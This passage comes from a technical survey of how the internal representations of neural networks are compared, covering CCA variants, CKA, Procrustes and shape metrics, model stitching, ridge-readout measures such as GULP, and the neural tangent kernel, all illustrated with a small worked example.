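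In the running example, B is A with the second unit tripled, so every weighted sum of A's units is also a weighted sum of B's. Both canonical correlations are therefore 1, and so is the score.

CCA gives every direction equal weight, even one that may be mostly noise. To address this, Maithra Raghu and colleagues proposed singular vector CCA (SVCCA) in 2017, which runs CCA on only the largest principal components, usually just enough to explain 99% of the variance. At that threshold, A and B keep both components and still score 1. If each kept only its largest component, the score would fall to 0.89, because the tripled unit affects which component is largest.

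Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Ari Morcos and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps all the correlations but weights them:

ρ_PW = Σ α_i ρ_i / Σ α_i, with α_i = Σ_j |h_i · x_j|

Here h_i is the list of values that the first network's i-th weighted sum takes on the n inputs, and x_j is the list of values for unit j on the same inputs. Sums that resemble the network's actual units count for more in the average. For A and B, every value being averaged is 1, so the score is again 1. The weights in the average come from only one network, so swapping the networks can change the score.

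Linear regression drops the requirement that the map be invertible. One predicts each unit of X from all the units of Y and reports the share of X's variance that the prediction explains:

R² = 1 − min_W ‖X − YW‖²_F / ‖X‖²_F

A and B predict each other perfectly, so R² is 1 in both directions, but R² generally depends on which network is used to predict the other. If A lost its second unit, the full network would still predict the remaining unit perfectly, but that unit would explain only 62.5% of the full network's variance. Regression is closely related to PWCCA. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the correlations and the dot products in the PWCCA formula turns it into R².

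### The dispute over linear invariance

Raghu and colleagues concluded that a similarity measure should ignore invertible linear changes to a layer's activations, because the next layer can undo them. Suppose activations X reach the next layer through weights W. If X is replaced with XM, for any invertible matrix M, and W with M⁻¹W, the next layer still receives XMM⁻¹W = XW. For network B, dividing the weights on the second unit by three would undo the change.

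Kornblith and colleagues proved in 2019 that no measure with this invariance can distinguish between wide layers whose representations have full rank. Let X and Y be n-by-p matrices of rank n, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, so p must be at least n. If s is unaffected by invertible linear changes to its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

Since the n rows of X are linearly independent, we can append p − n rows to obtain an invertible p-by-p matrix X′. We extend Y to Y′ in the same way and define M = X′⁻¹Y′. Then X′M = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation give XM = Y. Since M is invertible, s(X, Z) = s(XM, Z) = s(Y, Z).

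Some convolutional networks have layers this wide, with more units than the training set has images. A centred representation has rank at most n − 1, so with centring the problem starts at n − 1 units instead of n. The running example has three inputs and two units, so it already has this problem. An affine map can turn any triangle into any other, so CCA is 1 for every pair of networks that place the three inputs at the corners of a triangle.

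Suppose a network C represents the inputs (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) as (0,0), (10,0) and (0,1). C places (1,0) near (1,1) and puts (0,1) far away, whereas B groups (0,1) with (1,1). CCA gives B and C a perfect score of 1, but their linear CKA is only 0.35.

Adding probe inputs would fix this, but Kornblith and colleagues also object that gradient descent is sensitive to scale, which more data does not change. When gradient descent trains a linear readout, the error along each principal component shrinks at a rate that grows with the component's variance. A's larger component has 3 times the variance of its smaller one, and B's has about 13 times. If training stops early, a readout on B will have fitted the smaller component much less well, relative to the larger one, than a readout on A. This effect is missing from the next-layer argument because there we adjust the weights by hand, while a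 real network has to find them by training.

Scale also carries information that is consistent across networks. Kornblith and colleagues compared transformer layers just after an operation that rescales each channel. Using CKA, they found a checkerboard pattern, in which sublayers of two alternating types each resembled others of their own type. CCA could not show this pattern because rescaling the channels does not change its scores.

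The next-layer argument shows that two layers could support the same function, but, as the objection from gradient descent points out, they may not lead to the same function after training. Some measures fall between CCA and linear CKA. One of them, canonical ridge, adds a penalty to each side of CCA. With suitable normalisation, it gives CCA when both penalties are zero, linear CKA when both are very large, and the regression score when one is zero and the other very large. Kornblith and colleagues consider canonical ridge less useful for exploratory work because the user must choose the penalties.

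### Rotations and reflections

The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection Q that brings one representation as close as possible to the other. For centred X and Y, the squared distance that remains is

min_Q ‖XQ − Y‖²_F = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖YᵀX‖_*

where ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Dividing by the sizes of the representations removes the overall scale and leaves a cosine:

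cos θ = ‖YᵀX‖_* / (‖X‖_F ‖Y‖_F)

In the example, YᵀX has singular values of 2.32 and 0.43, which add up to 2.75. The norms of X and Y are 1.15 and 2.58, and their product is 2.98. Dividing the sum by the product gives a cosine of 0.92, or an angle of 22.8 degrees. The best alignment turns A clockwise by 14 degrees, but a gap remains because a rotation can't stretch one direction more than another.

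CKA starts from the same matrix YᵀX and adds up the squares of its singular values. The smaller singular value contributes 3% of that sum, compared with 16% of the Procrustes sum. Procrustes therefore gives weak directions more weight than CKA does, but less than CCA, which weights all directions equally.

The Procrustes cosine also depends only on the two similarity matrices. He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, write it as the normalised Bures similarity,

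tr((K^½ L K^½)^½) / √(tr K · tr L)

where K and L are the centred Gram matrices. Once only rotations and reflections are permitted, then, mapping one representation onto the other and comparing similarity matrices use the same information and differ in how they weight it. The matrix form also works for layers of different widths. *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) uses it to train a student network to match the representations of a teacher of another width.

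### One unit to one unit

The strictest view allows only permutations, so each unit must have a counterpart in the other network. With the same centring and scaling as before, the best one-to-one matching of A and B pairs the units in their existing order. The cosine is 0.89, an angle of 26.6 degrees, which is slightly worse than with a free rotation.

Another version pairs units by their correlation and averages the correlations. A and B score 1 despite the tripling, because correlation ignores each unit's scale, but a rotation would lower the score. For layers of unequal width, Klabunde and colleagues describe the soft matching distance, in which a unit's weight can be split among several partners to minimise the total distance.

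Real networks rarely meet such a strict standard. In 2018, Liwei Wang and colleagues used a looser one. They looked for a group of units in each of two networks such that every unit in either group could be written as a linear combination of the units in the other. Kornblith and colleagues report that the largest such groups were very small in intermediate layers.

The choice of transformations can change which networks count as closest:

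| Measure | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Procrustes cosine | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Cosine after one-to-one matching | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

C is closer to A than to B under CKA and Procrustes, but closer to B under one-to-one matching. After centring, C's large unit is A's first unit multiplied by −10. One-to-one matching can't reverse the sign because it only reorders units, whereas a reflection can.

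### Distances between many networks

A single score may be enough to compare two networks, but researchers with hundreds of networks want to sort them into clusters or draw a map of them. Many methods for doing this assume the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from network B to network C is at most the distance from B to A plus the distance from A to C. Without it, B and C can both be close to A and still be far from each other.

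Subtracting a similarity score from 1 can give a measure that violates the triangle inequality. One minus the Procrustes cosine is 0.08 between A and B, 0.17 between A and C, and 0.39 between B and C, which is more than the sum of the other two. One minus CKA also violates it, with values of 0.15, 0.21 and 0.65 for the same pairs. The Procrustes angles for these pairs are 22.8, 33.5 and 52.6 degrees, which satisfy the inequality.

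*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* gives two conditions under which the best alignment yields a true distance. The permitted transformations must form a group, so that one can reverse them and combine them, and they must preserve distances. To see why this works, suppose T₁ best aligns X with Y, and T₂ best aligns Y with Z. Their combination T₁T₂ is also permitted, so the distance from X to Z is at most

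‖XT₁T₂ − Z‖ ≤ ‖XT₁T₂ − YT₂‖ + ‖YT₂ − Z‖

Because T₂ preserves distances, the first term on the right equals ‖XT₁ − Y‖. The right side is therefore the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z.

CCA fits this scheme if one first rescales every principal component to equal variance (whitening) and then permits only rotations and reflections. One can also whiten partially. The angle between A and B is 22.8 degrees without whitening, about 16 degrees with halfway whitening, and zero with full whitening. For convolutional layers, the paper proposes a distance that permits rotations across channels but at most shifts across image positions, because flattening the grid and permitting every rotation would make a scrambled image equivalent to the original.

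In the paper's experiments, one minus the Procrustes cosine violated the triangle inequality for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and for 10,128 of 100,000 pairs of artificial networks. Replacing this score with the angle changed how the brain regions clustered.

He and colleagues used the angle to study data augmentation, which means training on altered images, such as cropped, rotated or noisy ones. They trained image classifiers with different kinds and strengths of augmentation, then compared the networks' responses to the same 10,000 unaltered test images. As the added noise grew stronger, the representations moved along an orderly path. The order disappeared when the researchers skipped rotating the representations to align them, even though the networks shared a design and a random seed.

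They also used the angle to compare the effect of augmentation with that of changing the random seed. Augmentation that added noise to a patch of the image changed the representation more than a new seed did only when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.2 or more.

They then measured the angles between paths that began at the same unaugmented network. For eight kinds of augmentation, the angles ranged from about 60 to 81 degrees, whereas random directions in a space of about a million dimensions would almost certainly be close to 90 degrees apart. Averaging the predictions of networks trained with two different kinds of augmentation tended to improve accuracy more when their paths diverged more. This result is only suggestive because it comes from eight methods and one network design, but it connects the distance to accuracy rather than to another similarity score.

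### Stitching

All these measures judge a map by how closely the activations match. Stitching judges it by whether the second network can use the result. One takes the front of one trained network, up to some layer, and the back of another, from the same layer on, and joins them with a new layer S:

F(x) = T(S(R(x)))

R is the front of the first network and T is the back of the second, and both stay frozen. S, the map between them, is usually affine. The score is the combined network's accuracy, often given as a share of the second network's own accuracy. To stitch A's front to B's back, S only has to triple the second unit's output.

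Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, stitched together pairs of convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights. They chose the map S in two ways. Direct matching uses least squares to fit S so that it brings the first network's activations as close as possible to the second's, which maximises R². Task-loss matching trains S so that the combined network reproduces the second network's outputs.

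Task-loss matching gave nearly perfect accuracy on most layers of a ResNet-20, and at least 80% of the second network's accuracy on the worst layer. Direct matching often worked well too, but accuracy collapsed on several layers. Least squares fits the activations without using the next layer's boundaries between classes, so the next layer can't always use the closest fit. On later layers, a rotation did as well as an unrestricted least-squares map, which supports the stricter notion of likeness for those layers.

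Csiszárik and colleagues also tracked similarity scores while training S. They started from the least-squares solution and compared the transformed activations with those of the second network. As the combined network improved, both R² and CKA fell. The drop in CKA is more informative, because R² started at its maximum and could only fall.

In a more direct test, they stitched a network to itself, starting with an S that changed nothing. They then trained S to lower CKA while preserving the network's accuracy. Accuracy stayed essentially the same while CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 for ordinary stitches between separately trained ResNets. The remaining layers evidently still work after large changes to the similarity matrix, so one network may be able to use another's representation even when their CKA is low.

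CKA can also be high when performance is poor, because it is invariant to rotation. Rotating a layer's activations leaves CKA at 1, but the next layer, with its weights fixed, will usually perform badly on the rotated values. The dimensions that explain the most variance are also not always the most useful to the next layer. When Csiszárik and colleagues restricted S to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, they got better accuracy with dimensions chosen by training on the task than with those that explained the most variance.

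Stitching can also overstate how similar two networks are. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that training S with the usual classification loss amounts to minimising a gap in usable information, which is what a given class of predictors can learn about the task from the second representation beyond what they can learn from the first. This gap can close even when the two networks rely on different evidence. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) cites a finding by Smith and colleagues that networks trained to use different visual cues for the same task can still be stitched together.

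Their remedy is to train S on artificial inputs. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the front network represents it almost exactly as it represents the image. The second network, run on its own, may respond differently to the artificial input and the image. S cannot reproduce that difference because it receives nearly the same activations for both, so the stitched network performs worse when the two networks differ in which inputs they treat as equivalent. By this test, networks trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs were less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested.

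## Networks are alike when the same things can be read out of them

Stitching tests whether one particular network can use another's representation. Representations can also be compared by what readers in general could extract from them, where a reader might be a later layer, another brain region or a classifier that a researcher adds. Two representations are alike in this sense if the same readers get the same results from both.

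Whether two networks count as alike depends on how capable the reader is. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines the extreme case, in which two representations are alike if neither carries any information about the input that the other lacks. Geometry then doesn't matter. Networks A, B and C from the running example all count as equivalent, because each gives the three inputs three different representations, which is all an unrestricted reader needs to tell the inputs apart. Kornblith and colleagues rejected mutual information as a measure because of this same difficulty. The ridge readout is a more useful reader, and its predictions have an exact formula.

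### Averaging over every possible target

Give each of the n probe inputs a target value and collect the values in a list z. If a ridge readout trains on these inputs, its predictions for the same inputs are

S_X z, with S_X = K(K + λI)⁻¹

where K is the first network's centred Gram matrix and λ is the penalty. The smoothing matrix S_X returns a blurred copy of the target that contains only what the readout could recover. The second network, with centred Gram matrix L, has its own smoothing matrix S_Y = L(L + λI)⁻¹. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, measure the agreement between the two networks on this target by the dot product of the two decoded signals, zᵀS_X S_Y z.

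To get a score that does not depend on one target, they average over random targets. Written out, the dot product is the sum of (S_X S_Y)_ij z_i z_j over all pairs of inputs. Suppose that the values for different inputs are uncorrelated and that each has a mean square of 1. Then z_i z_j averages 0 when i and j differ and 1 when they are the same, so only the diagonal entries survive:

average agreement = tr(S_X S_Y)

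Independent Gaussian labels satisfy these conditions. So do labels that equal √n on one randomly chosen input and zero on the rest.

The eigenvalues of the two Gram matrices show how the penalty affects this trace. As before, let λ_i and u_i be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K, and μ_j and v_j those of L. A smoothing matrix has the same eigenvectors as its Gram matrix, but it shrinks each eigenvalue, so

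tr(S_X S_Y) = Σ_i Σ_j [λ_i/(λ_i + λ)] [μ_j/(μ_j + λ)] (u_i · v_j)²

With a very heavy penalty, λ_i/(λ_i + λ) is close to λ_i/λ, and the sum approaches tr(KL)/λ². Up to a constant factor, this is the HSIC in the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the square root of the product of each network's agreement with itself cancels the constant and gives CKA. With no penalty, every nonzero component gets a weight of 1, and the sum equals the sum of the squared canonical correlations. The same division then gives their average if the two layers have equal width and full rank.

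For the running example, the normalised agreement falls from the CCA score to the CKA score as the penalty grows:

| Penalty λ | A and B | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (CCA) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Very large (CKA) | 0.85 | 0.35 |

Harvey and colleagues also describe a readout that gives CKA exactly, without taking a limit. Their general readout maximizes its match to the target minus two penalties, one on the activity of its output and one on the size of its weights. Ridge regression uses both penalties. Penalizing only the activity gives CCA, and penalizing only the weights gives CKA. In the CKA case, each unit's weight is proportional to that unit's covariance with the target, as it would be after one step of gradient descent from zero weights.

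We can therefore restate the dispute over linear invariance as a question about how long the readout is trained. CCA describes a readout trained until it fits as well as it can, which is what Raghu assumes in arguing that the next layer can undo any invertible map. CKA describes a readout that has barely begun to learn, and Kornblith's objection from gradient descent applies to readouts whose training stops early.

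### What Procrustes distance guarantees

Procrustes distance has no such exact interpretation, but Harvey and colleagues prove that it limits how much readouts can differ. Let D² be the average squared difference between the two decoded signals. The same averaging as above gives D² = ‖S_X − S_Y‖²_F. Let P be the Procrustes distance between two rescaled representations whose Gram matrices are S_X and S_Y. If both matrices have a trace of 1, then

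P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

R, the participation ratio of S_X − S_Y, is roughly the number of directions in which the two matrices differ. It is the square of the sum of the absolute eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. Under this scaling, R is at least 2.

If the Procrustes distance is small, the average difference between readouts must also be small. The reverse holds only when R is small. If two representations differ slightly in many directions, those differences can add up to a large Procrustes distance while the decoded signals stay close. The largest possible D is 2/√R, so it falls from 1.41 when R is 2 to 0.28 when R is 50.

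For networks A and B, with the CKA readout and both Gram matrices scaled to a trace of 1, P² is 0.16 and R is 2. The bounds then allow any D² between 0.01 and 0.30, and the actual value is 0.24. With bounds this wide, we can infer little about the readouts from a moderate Procrustes distance. Harvey and colleagues think the result explains an earlier observation by Nathan Cloos and colleagues that high Procrustes similarity went along with high CKA in practice.

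### GULP

*GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022), short for "GULP is Uniform Linear Probing", defines a distance between representations using ridge predictions. It first centres both representations and scales each to a mean squared length of 1. It then fits a ridge readout to each representation for the same target and takes the root mean square difference between the two sets of predictions. The GULP distance is the largest such difference over all targets whose mean square is at most 1. A small distance therefore means that the two readouts give similar predictions for every such target.

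For any λ above zero, GULP is invariant to rotations and reflections but to no other linear transformations, and it satisfies the triangle inequality. At λ = 0 it reduces to a form of CCA, and for large λ it is closely related to CKA, apart from the normalisation. It is computed from the same quantities as canonical ridge, which Kornblith and colleagues had set aside partly because the user must choose a penalty. Boix-Adserà and colleagues regard this choice as an advantage because λ is the penalty that the readout will use.

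The formula they use to compute GULP amounts to ‖S_X − S_Y‖²_F, which is Harvey's average over random targets, not the worst case. Their proof finds the worst target for each input separately and then averages over inputs, but the definition requires the same target for all inputs. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on the squared distance they defined. For networks B and C with λ = 1 and no rescaling, it gives 0.51, while the mean squared difference for the worst target is 0.32. A small value still rules out a large difference, but the formula can overstate the worst case.

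To test GULP, Boix-Adserà and colleagues took 37 networks pretrained on ImageNet and estimated the distances between them from 10,000 images. They then gave random Gaussian labels to 5,000 images, trained a ridge readout on each network and compared the readouts' predictions on 3,000 test images. For every penalty they tried, GULP with the same penalty ranked the pairs of networks more accurately than CKA, CCA or PWCCA did. The test favoured GULP because its formula averages over random labels like these, but the result shows that the average is informative about a single target and about new images. In a preliminary experiment with logistic readouts, which predict classes instead of numbers, GULP failed to predict the differences between readouts.

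The penalty also changes which networks look alike. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 1 to 10 hidden layers and 100 to 1,000 units per layer on images of handwritten digits. At λ = 10⁻⁶, the distances mostly reflected the rank of the representations, so wide, shallow networks were far from all the others. At λ = 10⁻², the networks grouped by depth, and among networks of equal depth, the wider ones were more alike. At λ = 1, the results closely resembled those from CKA.

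*Uniform Kernel Prober* (Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur, 2025) replaces the linear readout with kernel ridge regression, which applies a further kernel, such as the Gaussian, to the activations. The resulting distance ignores any change to the representation that leaves this kernel's values unchanged, so choosing a kernel amounts to choosing which tasks matter. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest member of the family, the plain distance between two centred kernel matrices, mainly because it is easier than CKA to estimate from limited data.

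### Which targets a representation makes easy

These averages treat all targets alike, but some targets are much easier to learn from a given representation than others. If the target is the eigenvector u_i, the readout returns it multiplied by λ_i/(λ_i + λ), which is close to one when λ_i is much larger than λ and close to zero when it is much smaller. Adding examples raises the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix roughly in proportion to their number, so a component with a tenth of the variance needs about ten times as many examples to be recovered equally well.

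Network B triples the second coordinate of its input, and its Gram matrix has the eigenvalues 6.18 and 0.49. Suppose the two targets are the first and second input coordinates, after centring. The component with the larger eigenvalue accounts for 99.7% of the variance of the second target but only 30% of the variance of the first.

| Target | Left unexplained in A | Left unexplained in B |
|---|---|---|
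| First coordinate | 33% | 33% |
| Second coordinate | 33% | 2% |

The figures are shares of the target's variance for λ = 1. Tripling the second unit makes the second coordinate much easier to read out and hardly affects the first. Lowering the first coordinate's figure to 2% in B as well would require training the readout on about ten copies of each input instead of one. With no penalty, all four figures would be zero.

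These figures concern inputs that the readout has already seen. For new inputs, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived the expected error with a method from statistical physics. Let W_i be the share of the target's variance along component i, and let λ_i now be the component's average variance per input. If the labels contain no noise, the share of the target that remains unexplained after p examples is

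Σ W_i κ² / [(1 − γ)(pλ_i + κ)²]

Here κ is an effective penalty that solves κ = λ + κ Σ λ_i/(pλ_i + κ), and γ = Σ pλ_i²/(pλ_i + κ)². With no examples, each component contributes its full share W_i. The error on a component falls substantially once pλ_i is well above κ, so components with large eigenvalues are always learned first. When λ is zero, κ is still positive as long as there are fewer examples than components, so components with small eigenvalues remain hard to learn even without an explicit penalty.

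In the formula, the eigenvalues determine how quickly the readout learns each component, and the shares W_i determine how much of the target lies in the components it learns quickly. Canatar and colleagues call the latter task-model alignment and measure it by adding up the shares in order, starting with the component that has the largest eigenvalue. If this running total is higher at every point for one target than for another, the readout will have a lower relative error on the first target for any number of examples.

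They tested the theory on handwritten digits, using a fixed kernel that corresponds to an infinitely wide two-layer network. Telling 0s from 1s took fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s, although the kernel's eigenvalues were very similar for the two pairs. The labels for 0s and 1s were better aligned with the kernel, with more of their weight on the components with large eigenvalues. The predicted learning curves matched the experiments closely. In another experiment, the researchers added noise to the labels, and the error at first rose with more data and then fell again, as the full formula also predicts.

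The kernel can also come from a trained network's layers. In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) fitted ridge readouts on 516 layers from 32 vision networks to predict recorded activity in four visual areas of the brain. The theory accounted for 97% of the variation in error across layers for the two later areas and 90% for the two earlier ones, V1 and V2.

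They then combined the eigenvalues of each network's first or last layer with the alignment of either layer and calculated the error each combination would produce. For V1, using the first layer's eigenvalues lowered the error, and the choice of alignment made little difference. For the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, using the last layer's alignment lowered the error. Two layers can therefore predict brain activity equally well for different reasons, which a single prediction score does not show.

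### The choice of targets

CKA and GULP are general because they average over random targets, most of which have no practical use. These targets assign uncorrelated values to different inputs, so two nearly identical photographs are as likely to get opposite labels as similar ones. A layer can reproduce only a small part of such a target. With 10,000 images and 500 units, even an unpenalised readout recovers on average at most 5% of the target's variance on its training images.

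An average can also hide disagreement on a target that someone cares about. With the CKA readout, the cosine between the decoded signals of networks B and C is 0.55 when the target marks (1,0) and 0.64 when it marks (0,1), but −0.39 when it marks (1,1). For the (1,1) target, the readout on B also gives a positive value to (0,1) and a negative value to (1,0), while the readout on C does the reverse.

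Harvey and colleagues give alternatives to the plain average. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(S_X S_Y + S_Y S_X) are the highest and lowest agreement on any target of unit length. If the relevant task is known, one can use its labels as z and skip the averaging. One can also draw random targets that tend to give similar inputs similar values. If Q is the matrix of correlations between those values, the average agreement becomes tr(S_X Q S_Y). Choosing Q requires deciding in advance which inputs count as similar, which is part of what the comparison was meant to determine.

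These formulas don't include the weights of the network's own later layers. Suppose the next layer of network B gives the tripled unit a weight of zero. The network then doesn't use the second coordinate, but that coordinate is still the easiest thing to read from B, and every score in this section stays the same. Harvey and colleagues accept that decoding accuracy may be an imperfect proxy for function, and experiments have found trained networks that leave readable information unused.

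## Networks are alike when they would learn alike: the neural tangent kernel

A readout trained on one frozen layer does not use the network's later weights, while ordinary training changes every layer. Comparing two networks as learners requires knowing how their outputs would change if training continued. A training step that raises a network's output on one photograph also changes its output on others, because all the outputs depend on the same parameters. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), measures how strongly training on one input affects the output on another. By this standard, two networks are alike if training on the same example would change their outputs in the same pattern.

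### From parameters to outputs

Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, for now a single number, and let θ be the list of all its parameters. Training lowers the squared loss ½ Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² over n training inputs. In gradient flow, which is gradient descent with very small steps, the parameters change at the rate

dθ/dt = −Σ (f(x_i) − y_i) ∇f(x_i)

where ∇f(x_i) lists the derivatives of the output on x_i with respect to every parameter. By the chain rule, the output on any input x then changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt. Putting the first equation into the second gives

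df(x)/dt = −Σ Θ(x, x_i)(f(x_i) − y_i), with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Θ is the neural tangent kernel. It is a kernel in the usual sense, with the parameter gradients as its features. For the training inputs it forms an n-by-n matrix, and the equation becomes

df/dt = −Θ(f − y)

where f and y list the outputs and the targets. For other losses, Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, replace the error f − y with the derivative of the loss with respect to the output.

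Like the Gram matrix, Θ has a size that depends only on the number of inputs, and reordering the hidden units leaves it unchanged.

The equation for df/dt is exact at every moment, but the gradients change as the parameters move, and Θ changes with them. If Θ stayed fixed, one could solve the equation. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give the solution for any input x at time t:

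f_t(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)ᵀ Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−Θt)) (y − f_0)

Here k(x) is the vector of Θ's values between x and each training input, f_0(x) is the output on x before training, and f_0 is the vector of initial outputs on the training inputs. If the initial outputs are all zero and training runs long enough, the prediction becomes k(x)ᵀΘ⁻¹y. This is the ridge readout's formula with no penalty and with the NTK in place of the layer's Gram matrix.

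When Θ is fixed, the error along each eigenvector shrinks as e^(−λ_i t), where λ_i is its eigenvalue. As with a linear readout, the error shrinks faster along eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues, so the smallest eigenvalue determines how long it takes to fit everything (*Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, 2019). Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) show in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* that even when the kernel is changing, the current eigenvalue multiplies the learning rate for its component at each step.

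Jacot and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They computed the leading components of the NTK for 512 digits, then set a target that differed from the network's initial output only along the second component. If the kernel stayed fixed, the output would move towards this target in a straight line. They trained networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units per layer, and the outputs of wider networks strayed less from the line.

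### One term per layer

The NTK is a sum over all the parameters, so we can group its terms by layer. In a fully connected network, each group contains a Gram matrix.

Let a_l(x) be the activations of layer l, with a_0(x) = x. Layer l computes its pre-activations z_l = W_l a_(l−1), then applies a function φ to each to get a_l. The last layer, L, has a single unit and no φ, so the output is f = z_L. Let δ_l(x) be the list of derivatives of the output with respect to the pre-activations of layer l. Each derivative measures how much the output would change if that pre-activation increased slightly.

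The weight in row i and column j of W_l multiplies activation j of the layer below and adds the result to pre-activation i. The derivative of the output with respect to this weight is therefore the i-th entry of δ_l(x) times the j-th entry of a_(l−1)(x). The gradient of the whole weight matrix is the outer product δ_l(x) a_(l−1)(x)ᵀ, and the dot product of two such gradients, for inputs x and x′, splits into two factors:

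Σ_i Σ_j δ_i a_j δ′_i a′_j = (Σ_j a_j a′_j)(Σ_i δ_i δ′_i)

The first factor is the similarity of the two inputs in the layer below, an entry of the Gram matrix K_(l−1). The second is the similarity of their gradients. Call the matrix of these gradient similarities G_l. Adding up all the layers gives

Θ = Σ K_(l−1) ∘ G_l, for l = 1 to L

where ∘ means multiplying the matrices entry by entry. Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, call the two factors the forward and the backward kernel. Each layer's term is also the NTK the network would have if only that layer could change.

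For the output layer, the derivative of f with respect to z_L is always 1, so every entry of G_L is 1 and the layer's term is K_(L−1), the Gram matrix of the last hidden layer. A ridge readout uses this same matrix, and Ramasesh and colleagues used it as Θ to explain forgetting when only the output weights change.

Training on x changes the output on x′ through a hidden layer's weights only if the two inputs activate similar units in the layer below and the output depends on the layer's own units in similar ways for both inputs. If either similarity is zero, the layer's term is zero.

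The two factors come from different parts of the network. K_(l−1) depends only on the layers below l. G_l depends on the later weights and on the slope of φ at each unit, because the gradients pass backwards through both:

δ_l = (W_(l+1)ᵀ δ_(l+1)) ∘ φ′(z_l)

Lou and colleagues show that in very deep networks with random weights, both kernels lose information about how inputs differ. The forward kernel loses more in layers farther from the input, and the backward kernel loses more in layers farther from the output. In their analysis, the losses balance in an intermediate layer whose position grows as L^(3/5).

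Splitting the kernel by layer is also useful in practice. The software library *TorchNTK* (2022) computes each layer's term separately. In one demonstration on images of the digits 6 and 9, the terms for two layers with the same number of parameters performed differently when each was used alone as a classifier.

### Same hidden layer, different learning

Two networks, D and E, show what the gradient factor adds in the running example. Each has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. In both, the hidden weights form the identity matrix, and the hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their pre-activation if it is positive and zero otherwise. The three inputs (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) have no negative coordinates, so both hidden layers reproduce them, as network A did. Only the output weights differ. D has (1,1), so it adds its two hidden activations, and E has (1,3),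 so it triples the second activation before adding.

The hidden layers and the inputs all have the same Gram matrix, with rows (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,2). Any measure that compares the hidden representations gives a perfect score.

The gradient with respect to the hidden pre-activations is the list of output weights, with a zero wherever the unit is inactive. A pre-activation of exactly zero counts as inactive here. The gradients are therefore:

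| Input | Gradient in D | Gradient in E |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,3) |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,3) |

These rows are the same as the representations of networks A and B in the original example, so D's gradient similarity matrix equals A's Gram matrix and E's equals B's. The CKA between D's and E's matrices is 0.85.

To get the hidden layer's term, multiply each gradient matrix entry by entry with the Gram matrix of the inputs. For D this gives the rows (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,4). For E it gives (1,0,1), (0,9,9) and (1,9,20). Adding the output layer's term, which is the Gram matrix of the hidden layer, gives the full tangent kernels:

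| | D: (1,0) | D: (0,1) | D: (1,1) | E: (1,0) | E: (0,1) | E: (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 22 |

The linear CKA between these two matrices is high, at 0.94, but the networks would learn quite differently. Suppose that both train on (1,0), with a target one unit above the current output, and on (0,1), with a target one unit below it. If the kernels stayed fixed, D's error would shrink as e^(−2t) on both inputs. E's error would shrink at the same rate on (1,0), but five times as fast, as e^(−10t), on (0,1).

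This difference also affects the third input, (1,1), on which neither network trains. In D, the two corrections always cancel there, so the output doesn't change. In E, the correction from (0,1) arrives first. The output at (1,1) has fallen by 0.53 at t = 0.2, and it returns to its starting value only as the error on (1,0) disappears. We could not predict this from the hidden layers alone, because D and E would have identical tangent kernels if their hidden weights were frozen, and a readout trained on either layer would behave the same way.

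One layer's similarity matrix therefore does not determine the NTK. In this example, even the matrices of all the layers below the output do not determine it.

CKA also removes information that matters for learning. A network whose kernel was ten times as large everywhere would learn ten times as fast at the same learning rate, yet it would score 1 against the original. Centring removes the part of the kernel that moves all outputs up or down together. Jacot and colleagues found that this part was by far the largest for the handwritten digits. The first component was almost constant, and its eigenvalue of 0.0457 was about 42 times the second. Centring helps in comparing how networks distinguish between inputs, but it hides how fast they learn the average output.

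### Biases, several outputs and shared weights

The decomposition above assumes a network with no biases, one output and a separate weight for each connection. Real networks usually violate at least one of these assumptions.

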